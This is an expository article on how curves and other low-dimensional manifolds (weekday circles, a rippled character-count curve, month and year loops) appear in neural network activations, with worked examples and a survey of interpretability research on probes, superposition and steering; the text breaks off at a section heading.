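# Curves and other low-dimensional manifolds in neural network activations: how they are detected and whether models compute with them

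## What does it mean for activations to lie on a curve?

A feature manifold is the curve, surface or other low-dimensional shape that a neural network's internal states trace as one concept takes its different values. In language models, the days of the week and the months of the year form loops, and the years of the twentieth century form a long winding line. In image models, colours lie on smooth surfaces along which hue, saturation and lightness vary. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects these and many other cases, including a genome model in which the tree of life lies on a manifold. Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a network has learned and how it computes by examining its internals. Most interpretability tools were built on the simpler assumption that each concept is one straight direction, and the curves make sense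 only in contrast to that assumption.

### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one position in its input. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass every token position through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions, and perceptron layers process each position separately. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the outputs of all these layers combine in a residual stream, a running vector for each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models often used in this research, this vector has 4,096 entries. The activation at the word "Tuesday" halfway up the stack is therefore a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

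We can't see a high-dimensional activation space directly, but principal component analysis (PCA) gives a first view of it. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two or three of these directions often shows their overall shape.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a known variable from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The result depends a good deal on which variable the researcher picks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white discs were only 62 to 75%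 accurate, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% on the same network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without choosing a variable in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for each direction, z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A penalty or a cap keeps most of the strengths at zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input.

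Linear probes and SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space that add together. The idea goes back to the finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularised the phrase in 2022. New papers using it rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025, according to a count by Lee and colleagues, and a substantial share of those they classified assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. Lee and colleagues also distinguish the strong claim that all features are directions, which a single counterexample would refute, from the weak claim that some are, which almost nothing could refute.

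A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, and a language model surely represents more concepts than that. In the proposed solution, called superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This causes interference, since a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Linear readout can still work in wider spaces. *How Many Features Can a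 Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a width of order k² log m is enough for it when at most k of m features are active together, so the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the width.

### From rays to curves

A direction carries one number, the strength of the concept. That suits a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which a text mentions more or less strongly or not at all. It suits the day of the week less well, because a text can mention any of seven days, which have an order and are closer to some days than to others.

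In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The set is an interval for years, a circle of 365 days for dates, and a single point for an all-or-nothing concept. They then assume a continuous, one-to-one match between the values and the directions that represent them. If that holds, the represented shape must have the same topology as the concept, meaning the properties that stretching and bending don't change. Years would then lie on a curve with two ends, and dates on a closed loop. Topology doesn't determine how much the curve bends, and the bending turns out to be considerable.

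A manifold has both an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) explain the difference in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, which concerns recordings from animal brains, where the two had also been confused. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that fully contains the manifold (*Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing*, 2023). A ring has intrinsic dimension one, since a single angle locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if it lies flat and three or more if it bends out of the plane. PCA measures only the embedding dimension, and only roughly, as the number of components needed to capture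 a chosen share of the variance (80% is a common choice in neuroscience). Both dimensions are one for a straight line, so the distinction doesn't matter when a feature is represented as a single direction.

An activation usually reflects many concepts at once, so a curve for one of them has to share the space with the rest. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the activation as a sum:

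x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), over the few concepts i that are active on the input.

Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, and fᵢ is the map that places this manifold in activation space. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday in March, x would be the sum of a point on the weekday curve, a point on the month curve, a point on the temperature curve, and terms for whatever else the sentence is about. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case of this additive model in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin. Each term is then a strength times a fixed direction, fᵢ(mᵢ) = aᵢdᵢ, and the sum becomes x = Σ aᵢdᵢ. Superposition also occurs in the additive model. If concept i needs a flat space of kᵢ dimensions, the concepts must overlap as soon as the kᵢ add up to more than the width of the residual stream.

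*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier hypothesis of the same form, called multi-dimensional superposition, in which x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ. Each fᵢ is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a subspace nearly at right angles to all the others. Each fᵢ must also be irreducible, meaning that no rotation can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. This prevents researchers from combining two unrelated directions and calling the result a two-dimensional feature. Bhalla and colleagues focus on the shape that the values of fᵢ form within their subspace, which the irreducibility condition does not specify.

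Neither formula is an established fact about networks. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks satisfy theirs; they chose it as a setting in which they could prove things. In a footnote, they describe the term "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a manifold is a continuous set that looks flat at close range, with no corners or branches. Researchers have a finite, noisy cloud of points that seems to follow a bent shape, and for weekdays they have only seven values to draw a curve through.

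### Seven weekdays on a circle

The weekday example is small enough to work through by hand. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and call the number α. Pick any two unit vectors u and v at right angles in the 4,096-dimensional space, and put day α at

x(α) = c + cos(2πα/7) u + sin(2πα/7) v,

where c stands for everything the seven activations have in common. Engels and colleagues use the same pair of coordinates, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), as the target for the circular probes they fit to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The intrinsic dimension is one and the embedding dimension is two. The other 4,094 dimensions have no effect on the distances between days.

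Two days that are k steps apart lie 2 sin(πk/7) from each other in a straight line and 2πk/7 along the circle:

| Days apart | Straight line | Along the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 |

For neighbouring days, the distance along the curve and the straight-line distance are nearly equal. For days three apart, the distance along the curve is 38% longer. In a straight line, Thursday is a little over twice as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but along the curve it is three times as far.

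The straight line from Monday to Thursday also leaves the circle. Its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, whereas every actual day is at distance 1. The midpoint of the shorter arc from Monday to Thursday is between Tuesday and Wednesday, still at distance 1.

If a researcher keeps only the direction u, Monday scores 1.00, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90. Turning the direction ten degrees toward v breaks the ties, but the order from highest to lowest is then Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No angle puts the days in weekly order, because the week is a cycle and a line has two ends. Keeping both u and v recovers the position of every day on the circle.

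A flat circle is an idealisation of real activations. In the plots of Engels and colleagues, the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. The component that varies most tracks intensity, or how strongly the concept is present, rather than which day it is. Intensity shows up as the radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than to a circle. Calling the curve "one-dimensional" ignores this extra dimension by convention. Modell and colleagues scaled the same kind of Mistral 7B data to unit length and plotted it in three dimensions instead of two. The loops for days and months also rise and fall along the third component, which the two-dimensional view had hidden.

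### Is a circle linear?

An earlier version of the paper by Engels and colleagues set off an argument, much of it about terminology, over whether such circles refute the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who helped develop the 2022 formulation, conceded that it had conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. The weekday circle violates only the first claim. A weekday vector can still be added to other vectors, and scaling it up represents the same day more strongly. Olah thought the second claim was much more fundamental, because most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but the field would have to start over if addition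 and scaling failed.

Engels and colleagues accept this reading. In a footnote, they call their features linear because a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and non-linear, as in their title, because that subspace has more than one dimension. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point more formally. It treats a one-dimensional feature as a line through the origin and a k-dimensional linear feature as a k-dimensional subspace. Any invertible linear map turns lines into lines and k-dimensional subspaces into k-dimensional subspaces. On this account, the hypothesis is a family of claims, and we must specify what kind of object a feature is supposed to be before we can say whether it is linear.

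Representations that are non-linear in the stronger sense do exist, at least in small networks. Lee and colleagues cite a result by Róbert Csordás and co-workers on recurrent networks, an older design. These networks stored a token's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction, so different positions lay in concentric layers. Scaling such a vector changes its meaning, which violates Olah's second rule.

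The distinction also explains why linear probes do so well on curved features. Olah argues that each point on the manifold, together with all its scalings, is a ray with one fixed meaning. In the worked example, scoring each day against the direction from the centre to Wednesday gives 1.00 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for all other days. A linear detector with a threshold of 0.8 therefore identifies Wednesdays perfectly. The same detector would work if the seven days were seven unrelated directions, so a successful probe for one value is very weak evidence about whether the values form a curve.

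Researchers still disagree on a substantive question, whether directions or curves are more basic. Mackey and colleagues point out that two one-dimensional features with strongly correlated strengths can together trace a bent shape, so one could regard the directions as basic and the curve as a by-product. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a theory of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, in which every representation is a sparse sum of one-dimensional atoms. They prove that the atoms are unique under certain conditions, and they find support in two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries. This is decent evidence that many one-dimensional features are stable, but it is weaker support for treating the weekday circle as two separate features. They acknowledge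 that no dictionary could disentangle two atoms that always occur together, and the two coordinates of a circle are close to being such a pair. Olah suggested looking at continuity instead. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single continuous feature is the more natural description.

Mackey and colleagues tried to measure how much of a language model's activity is curved. A point on a ray lies along the ray's tangent, whereas a point on a circle centred on the origin is at right angles to its tangent. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which the manifold locally extends should therefore keep the straight parts and discard most of the curved ones. They tried this on three open models, Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, and measured what remained using a readout that translates an activation into the tokens it makes more likely. Most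 of the readable content was in the straight part, with exceptions in tasks already known to have curved geometry. They call the split a heuristic, and the readout is a linear map, which may favour content that lies along directions. The result still fits *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers but says that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

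### Counting the characters in a line

Weekdays are a simple case, with seven familiar values. The most thoroughly studied curve so far represents a quantity that the text doesn't state, the number of characters so far in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in text of fixed width. Old emails, source code and scanned court rulings often start a new line after a set number of characters, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict the newlines. A person can see the edge of the page, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains.

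In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the word "called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should predict a newline instead. To do this, the model must track the number of characters since the last newline (the line character count), infer the maximum line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet produced. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it puts newlines in the right places with high probability.

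Gurnee and colleagues found that as the character count increases, the activations follow a twisting curve. The curve has intrinsic dimension one and lies in a subspace of about six dimensions. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variance, so a high R² doesn't show that the activations lie on a line. Similarly, position along the axis of a coiled spring is a good linear measure of how far along the wire a point lies, but it doesn't show that the wire is coiled.

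### What directions miss

Curves matter in practice because the usual methods for reading and controlling a model assume that it represents concepts as directions. For example, researchers add a steering vector to activations during a run to push the output toward some concept. If the activations lie on a curve shaped like a spring, adding a vector parallel to the spring's axis generally moves a point off the curve.

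In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) saw this consequence in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved activations from one weekday to another while the model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Along a curve fitted through the days, the model's probability shifted through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some of their tasks unrelated tokens became more likely than any sensible answer near the midpoint. This is roughly what one would expect from the worked example for a point 0.22 from the centre. Goodfire describes the same failure in a model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. On straight paths between two positions, the picture became garbled or the car appeared somewhere else.

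An SAE can only represent directions, so it tends to cover a curve with many separate features, each active on one stretch. A researcher who reads the features' labels one at a time may not notice that they belong together. Goodfire gives the example of a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". The SAE features along it had labels such as words beginning with "Port" and the token "Horde".

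Goodfire, which sells work of this kind, expects that understanding this geometry will lead to more reliable control and safer models. Its examples, weekdays and a toy car, are limited support for such a broad expectation. Its claim about the concepts that matter most to safety is conditional. Goodfire says that if truthfulness is a direction, steering vectors for it will work robustly, but if its geometry is more complex, they will do nothing or make the model incoherent.

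## Why would a network bend a one-dimensional quantity?

The character count in the line-breaking task is a single number between 1 and 150, but Claude 3.5 Haiku represents it in about six dimensions. A straight line would be simpler. Some researchers explain the extra dimensions by the computations the network has to do on the count. Others attribute curves of this kind to regularities in the training text, which a network would learn whether or not they were useful.

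### The cost of a straight line

Gurnee and colleagues start from the model's need to distinguish neighbouring character counts, such as 41 and 42, anywhere in a line so that it can decide whether the next word fits. If the model placed the counts along a ray with a gap of δ between neighbours, the vector for 150 would be 149δ longer than the vector for 1. With δ large enough to exceed the noise in the activations, the vectors at the far end would become very long, which is a problem for a transformer. Shrinking δ to avoid this would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

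Normalisation makes the problem worse, because a transformer rescales activations to a standard size before its layers process them. This keeps a vector's direction but discards most of the information in its length. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, however long it is, so 150 counts along it would be at most 1.2 degrees apart on average.

At the opposite extreme, the model could give every count its own direction at right angles to all the others. That would use 150 dimensions for one variable. It would also ignore the order of the counts by placing them all equally far apart, so an error of two characters would be as bad as an error of a hundred. This matters because the model's estimate is imprecise. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained after layer 1 have a typical error of five characters.

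A curve in a few dimensions is the compromise. The vectors for all its points can have about the same length, while neighbouring counts are similar and distant counts are well separated. The curve itself has no maximum length, because it can keep winding through the available space. If this argument is right, a variable with a smaller range should need fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found this for the number of characters remaining, which they studied only below 40. Two components capture 92% of its variance, whereas the full character count needs six to reach 95%. This result is consistent with the argument, but it is a single comparison within one model.

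They also give a second reason: a linear map can only scale or shift a number on a line. If the model compared the count with the line width by multiplying the two, the product would keep growing with the count and would not peak near the end of the line. In two or more dimensions, a linear map can rotate the curve of counts until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest just before the line is full. Some attention heads in Haiku perform such a rotation.

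Modell and colleagues suggest a more general version of this advantage. If the values z between 0 and 1 lie on a plain arc, a linear readout can recover z but not much else. If the curve also has coordinates proportional to z², z³ and so on up to zᵖ, a linear readout can compute any polynomial of degree p. Such a curve occupies p + 2 dimensions. Since each layer begins by applying linear maps to its input, a more bent curve would make more functions of z available to later layers. They propose this as a working hypothesis and do not test it.

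### Where the ripples come from

As two counts move apart on Haiku's curve, the similarity between their vectors falls, turns negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and call the corresponding bends in the curve "ripples". They show that ringing results from squeezing a curve into too few dimensions. They use a circle of points to show this because the ends of a line would complicate the analysis.

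We can calculate one version by hand. Suppose we want to give each point on a circle a unit vector, so that the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle θ between their points. The similarity should fall linearly from 1 at 0 degrees to 0 at 60 degrees and stay at 0 beyond that. With enough dimensions, we can meet these conditions exactly.

Now write all the similarities in a matrix. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. The eigenvectors of any circulant matrix are Fourier modes, meaning sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the circle. The eigenvalues come from the strengths of these waves in the similarity function, which in this case is

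s(θ) = 0.167 + 0.304 cos θ + 0.228 cos 2θ + 0.135 cos 3θ + 0.057 cos 4θ + …

The constant takes up one dimension, and each further term takes up two, one for the cosine wave and one for the sine wave. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the constant and the first two pairs of waves. The remaining terms add up to 0.699 at θ = 0, so every vector has become shorter. Dividing by 0.699 gives the new cosine similarity:

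(0.167 + 0.304 cos θ + 0.228 cos 2θ) / 0.699

| Angle between points | Intended similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 60° | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 90° | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 110° | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 150° | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.13 |

In the full series, the waves cancel one another wherever the similarity should be zero. Without the faster waves, the cancellation is incomplete, so the similarity drops below zero at about 81 degrees and becomes positive again at about 146 degrees. As a result, a point is more similar to the point directly opposite than to a point a quarter of the way round.

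The same waves describe the shape of the curve. One pair of coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, traces a circle. A second pair, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, has a slightly smaller amplitude and goes round twice for each turn of the first, which adds the ripples. The resulting curve is 1.32 times as long as a circle of the same radius, so neighbouring points are 32% farther apart, which provides the gain in resolution that the capacity argument requires.

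The waves also allow a single linear map, a rotation, to slide the whole curve along itself. The map turns the first pair of coordinates by some angle and the second pair by twice that angle, which moves every point the same distance along the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether ripples appear when attraction and repulsion determine the positions of points. They simulated a looped sequence of 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in the sequence and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve, and their inner products show two extra bands of similarity. A narrower zone of attraction or more dimensions produces more curvature. In three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball, much like the loops that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours and dates.

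The simulation shows that packing many ordered points into a small space is enough to produce ripples. Gurnee and colleagues put the forces in by hand, so it doesn't show that training exerts such forces. They also note that the simulated curves generally lack the sliding property. Packing alone would explain the ripples in Haiku, but the rotation requires something closer to the regular waves of the Fourier construction.

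Haiku's curve is close to that construction. Fourier waves capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible. Part of the mismatch comes from dilation, the gradual loss of resolution at higher counts. From layer 0 to layer 3, the main similarity peak narrows and the secondary peaks grow, as the calculation predicts for a sharper representation in limited space. PCA can produce ripples by itself, but here they also appear in the similarities between probe vectors.

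### Symmetry in the text

The circle of months also occurs in models with no later layers that could use it. Word embeddings such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found both the circle of months and the curve of years in such embeddings and derived the shapes from the co-occurrence counts (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

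They build on an earlier result that these embeddings approximately factorise a matrix M with the entries

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur in the same stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word separately. The entry of M for words i and j is zero if they co-occur as often as expected by chance, and positive if they co-occur more often. Each principal component of the embeddings is an eigenvector of M, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value.

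The central assumption is translation symmetry. For months, this means that M_ij depends only on the interval between months i and j, so January and February co-occur as much as November and December do. The part of M that covers the months is then circulant, like the similarity matrix in the worked example, and its eigenvectors are the same waves. Here the similarities come from the text rather than from a need for resolution.

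In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months and of years falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. If σ measures how slowly it falls off, the nth wave around the year has the amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn,

on a scale where the year has length 2. Slower waves have larger amplitudes, so the first two principal components show a circle, and the third adds a faster wave that bends the circle into a saddle. Years need a separate derivation because a timeline has two ends. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too. It gives waves with non-integer frequencies, and the first two components form an open loop.

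The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, both for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020. There were also deviations with understandable causes. The curve of years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they are no longer interchangeable with others. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, that distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

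In one test, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level, which removed all direct evidence about which months are close to each other. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out May). The order must have come from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. They explain that the season affects so many words that the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves become very large. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months therefore barely moves the eigenvectors.

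*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeats the analysis of months on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia (17 million tokens). The average co-occurrence at each interval predicted the co-occurrence of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. The embeddings matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The paper also extends the theory to symmetries other than cycles. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, and the learned chord vectors matched them with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

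This is good evidence that text statistics shape word embeddings, but the case for language models is weaker. The proofs and the experiment that removed the co-occurrence of months apply only to word embeddings. For Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted and observed shapes match, but another cause could also produce that match. Even for word embeddings, the simplest form of their assumption is false, since it requires M to have no negative eigenvalues and the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well but usually gets their absolute sizes wrong.

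### When overlap helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between features can be useful if the features are correlated. This may help explain why a network would represent the twelve months in a single plane, which is hard to explain under the usual account of superposition, where overlap is noise that the network has to suppress.

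They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a small number of dimensions and then rebuilds it. The input was a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. If word i has the direction wᵢ and fᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, the network rebuilds it as

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), summed over all other words j.

The sum is the interference from the other words. If words occurred independently, it would only add errors. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so an overlap between their directions lets "December" help reconstruct "Christmas". If "Christmas" is absent, the ReLU and a negative bias bᵢ can suppress the false signal.

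This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If a network stores d words separately, each word needs a vector of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to roughly d. If it keeps only the m strongest patterns of correlation, they add up to m. Networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore tend to keep only the strongest patterns, especially if m is much smaller than d. The month vectors in the trained autoencoder formed a circle, as did the months in a PCA of the raw word lists.

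The circle forms only when the autoencoder has few dimensions relative to the number of features. Prieto and colleagues tested this with twelve artificial features whose correlations form a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction. In the Wikipedia autoencoder, the months also became almost orthogonal as dimensions were added, while the Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement up to a higher number.

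Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts curved embeddings even when there is room for every wave. The difference comes from the training objective. Word embeddings are trained to reproduce co-occurrences, so their similarities stay the same in a wider space. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce individual words, and it drops the correlations between them once it has room for every word. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a different task from both, so it is unclear whether its circles would persist in a much wider residual stream.

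### Distances along the curve

Bending makes similarities hard to interpret, whatever its cause. In the five-dimensional example, opposite points had a higher cosine similarity than points 90 degrees apart. Modell and colleagues show how the true distances could still be recovered. They assume that, for nearby values z and z′ of a feature, the cosine similarity of their representations is a smooth, decreasing function g of d², the squared distance between the values. They make no assumption about values that are far apart.

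For unit vectors, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. If two values a distance d apart have cosine similarity g(d²), the squared distance between their activations is 2 − 2g(d²), which is approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small. A small step of size d in the concept therefore covers a distance of about √(−2g′(0)) · d in activation space, and the factor is the same everywhere. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem that the length of any path along the manifold equals the length of the corresponding path through the concept, times this constant. So the shortest path between two points on the manifold corresponds to the shortest path between the two values.

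In the worked example, g′(0) is −0.87 with angles in radians, which gives a factor of 1.32, the same factor by which the ripples lengthened the curve. Going halfway round always covers twice the distance of going a quarter of the way, even though the cosine similarities suggest the opposite.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes between points through the resulting graph. For dates, the length of the route was nearly proportional to the number of days between the two dates around the year, with a correlation of 0.97. For colours, the match with the colour wheel was weak.

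The years lay on the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to match the number of years between them. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), choosing 2019 because GPT-2 came out then, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. The model plausibly separates recent years more finely. But they chose this scale after calendar years had failed to fit, and enough freedom in choosing a scale can make many ordered curves fit. A stretched timeline also departs from exact translation symmetry, under which all decades would have the same length.

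The distances usually matched only after the text embeddings were projected onto a few principal components. One possible reason is the exponential co-occurrence in Karkada and colleagues' theory. An exponential has a sharp corner at distance zero, so it violates the smoothness assumption, and a continuous curve with exactly those similarities would have infinite length. Keeping only the slow waves rounds off the corner and makes the length finite.

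### Use or inheritance?

We can't tell from ripples whether a curve exists because the network needs it or because the text contains it, since both explanations start from similarities that depend only on distance and lead to the same waves. Both may also be true of the same curve. The text could supply the similarities, limited space could cut off the fast waves, and later layers could use the result.

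Some cases fit one explanation better than the other. Word embeddings have no later layers, so their circle of months can't exist to serve a later computation. The character count is harder to attribute to word statistics. Karkada and colleagues list it among the phenomena that motivate their theory, but their theorems are about words, and no word marks the 42nd character of a line. Haiku has to build that curve from the lengths of tokens, so a practical need for it is the more natural explanation.

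Prieto and colleagues also produced curves without any correlations in the data. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and on the compass directions between pairs of American cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities were correlated. The networks still learned a circle for the numbers and a map for the cities. Keeping only the coordinates of these shapes preserved 94% accuracy in addition and 93% for the cities, while removing them left 3% and 22%. Prieto and colleagues therefore treat such shapes as a separate class that forms because the task requires the values. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a similar effect in the addition of numbers that span several tokens. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, and training on such sums produces circles.

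The capacity argument is the only main explanation in which the bent shape serves a computation. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, argue that neither packing nor symmetry in the data shows how a network uses the resulting geometry. They trained a minimal attention model to report the largest number it had seen so far, using numbers from 1 to 1,000. The model's number vectors formed a curve, but a single straight direction largely determined which number was larger. The remaining dimensions identified the number.

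They also prove that even identification doesn't require curvature. If number i is placed at the point (aᵢ, 1), on a straight line that misses the origin, and each candidate j gets the score 2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ², the correct number always has the highest score. However, its lead over a neighbour is only the square of the gap between them, so a line with many closely spaced numbers is vulnerable to noise. The capacity argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, in which a straight line can identify many numbers but needs a large range or very little noise.

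Full-sized models don't always use the bend either. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers largely along single directions, even though its number representations are curved. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but adds them with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers.

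## How is a curve found when the variable is known?

Researchers found most of the curves described so far by picking a variable, such as the weekday or the character count, and then searching the activations for it. Search methods differ in how much they assume about the curve's shape. A linear probe assumes a straight line, so its success is easy to misread.

### Why a linear probe accepts a bent curve

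Gurnee and colleagues first fit a linear regression from Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream to the character count, which gave the R² of 0.985 mentioned earlier. R² measures only how well one projection of the activations follows the count, so the curve could have any shape in the remaining dimensions.

A linear probe would score practically the same on a half circle as on Haiku's activations. Suppose a network places the counts from 1 to 150 at equal intervals along a half circle, without any noise. If the angle θ runs from 0 to π, the position along the diameter is −cos θ, and the squared correlation between θ and cos θ is 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The other coordinate, sin θ, doesn't help the probe, because it rises over the first half of the counts and falls over the second.

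This probe is typically off by 5 characters, but its predictions are 14 characters too high at the start of the line and 14 too low at the end, where the half circle runs at right angles to its diameter. A plot of the errors against the count would reveal the bend. This check is weaker for more complicated curves. If the network adds cos 3θ as a third coordinate, the curve has more bends, but the R² of the best linear probe rises to 0.998 because a mix of cos θ and cos 3θ can be closer to a straight line in θ than cos θ alone.

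Comparison with a more flexible, non-linear probe does not necessarily settle the matter. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) warns that such a probe may compute a variable itself from simpler features that the model represents linearly. Even a linear probe can combine features to some extent. If a model has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", a probe along their sum will seem to have found a feature for red triangles.

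### Averaging the activations for each value

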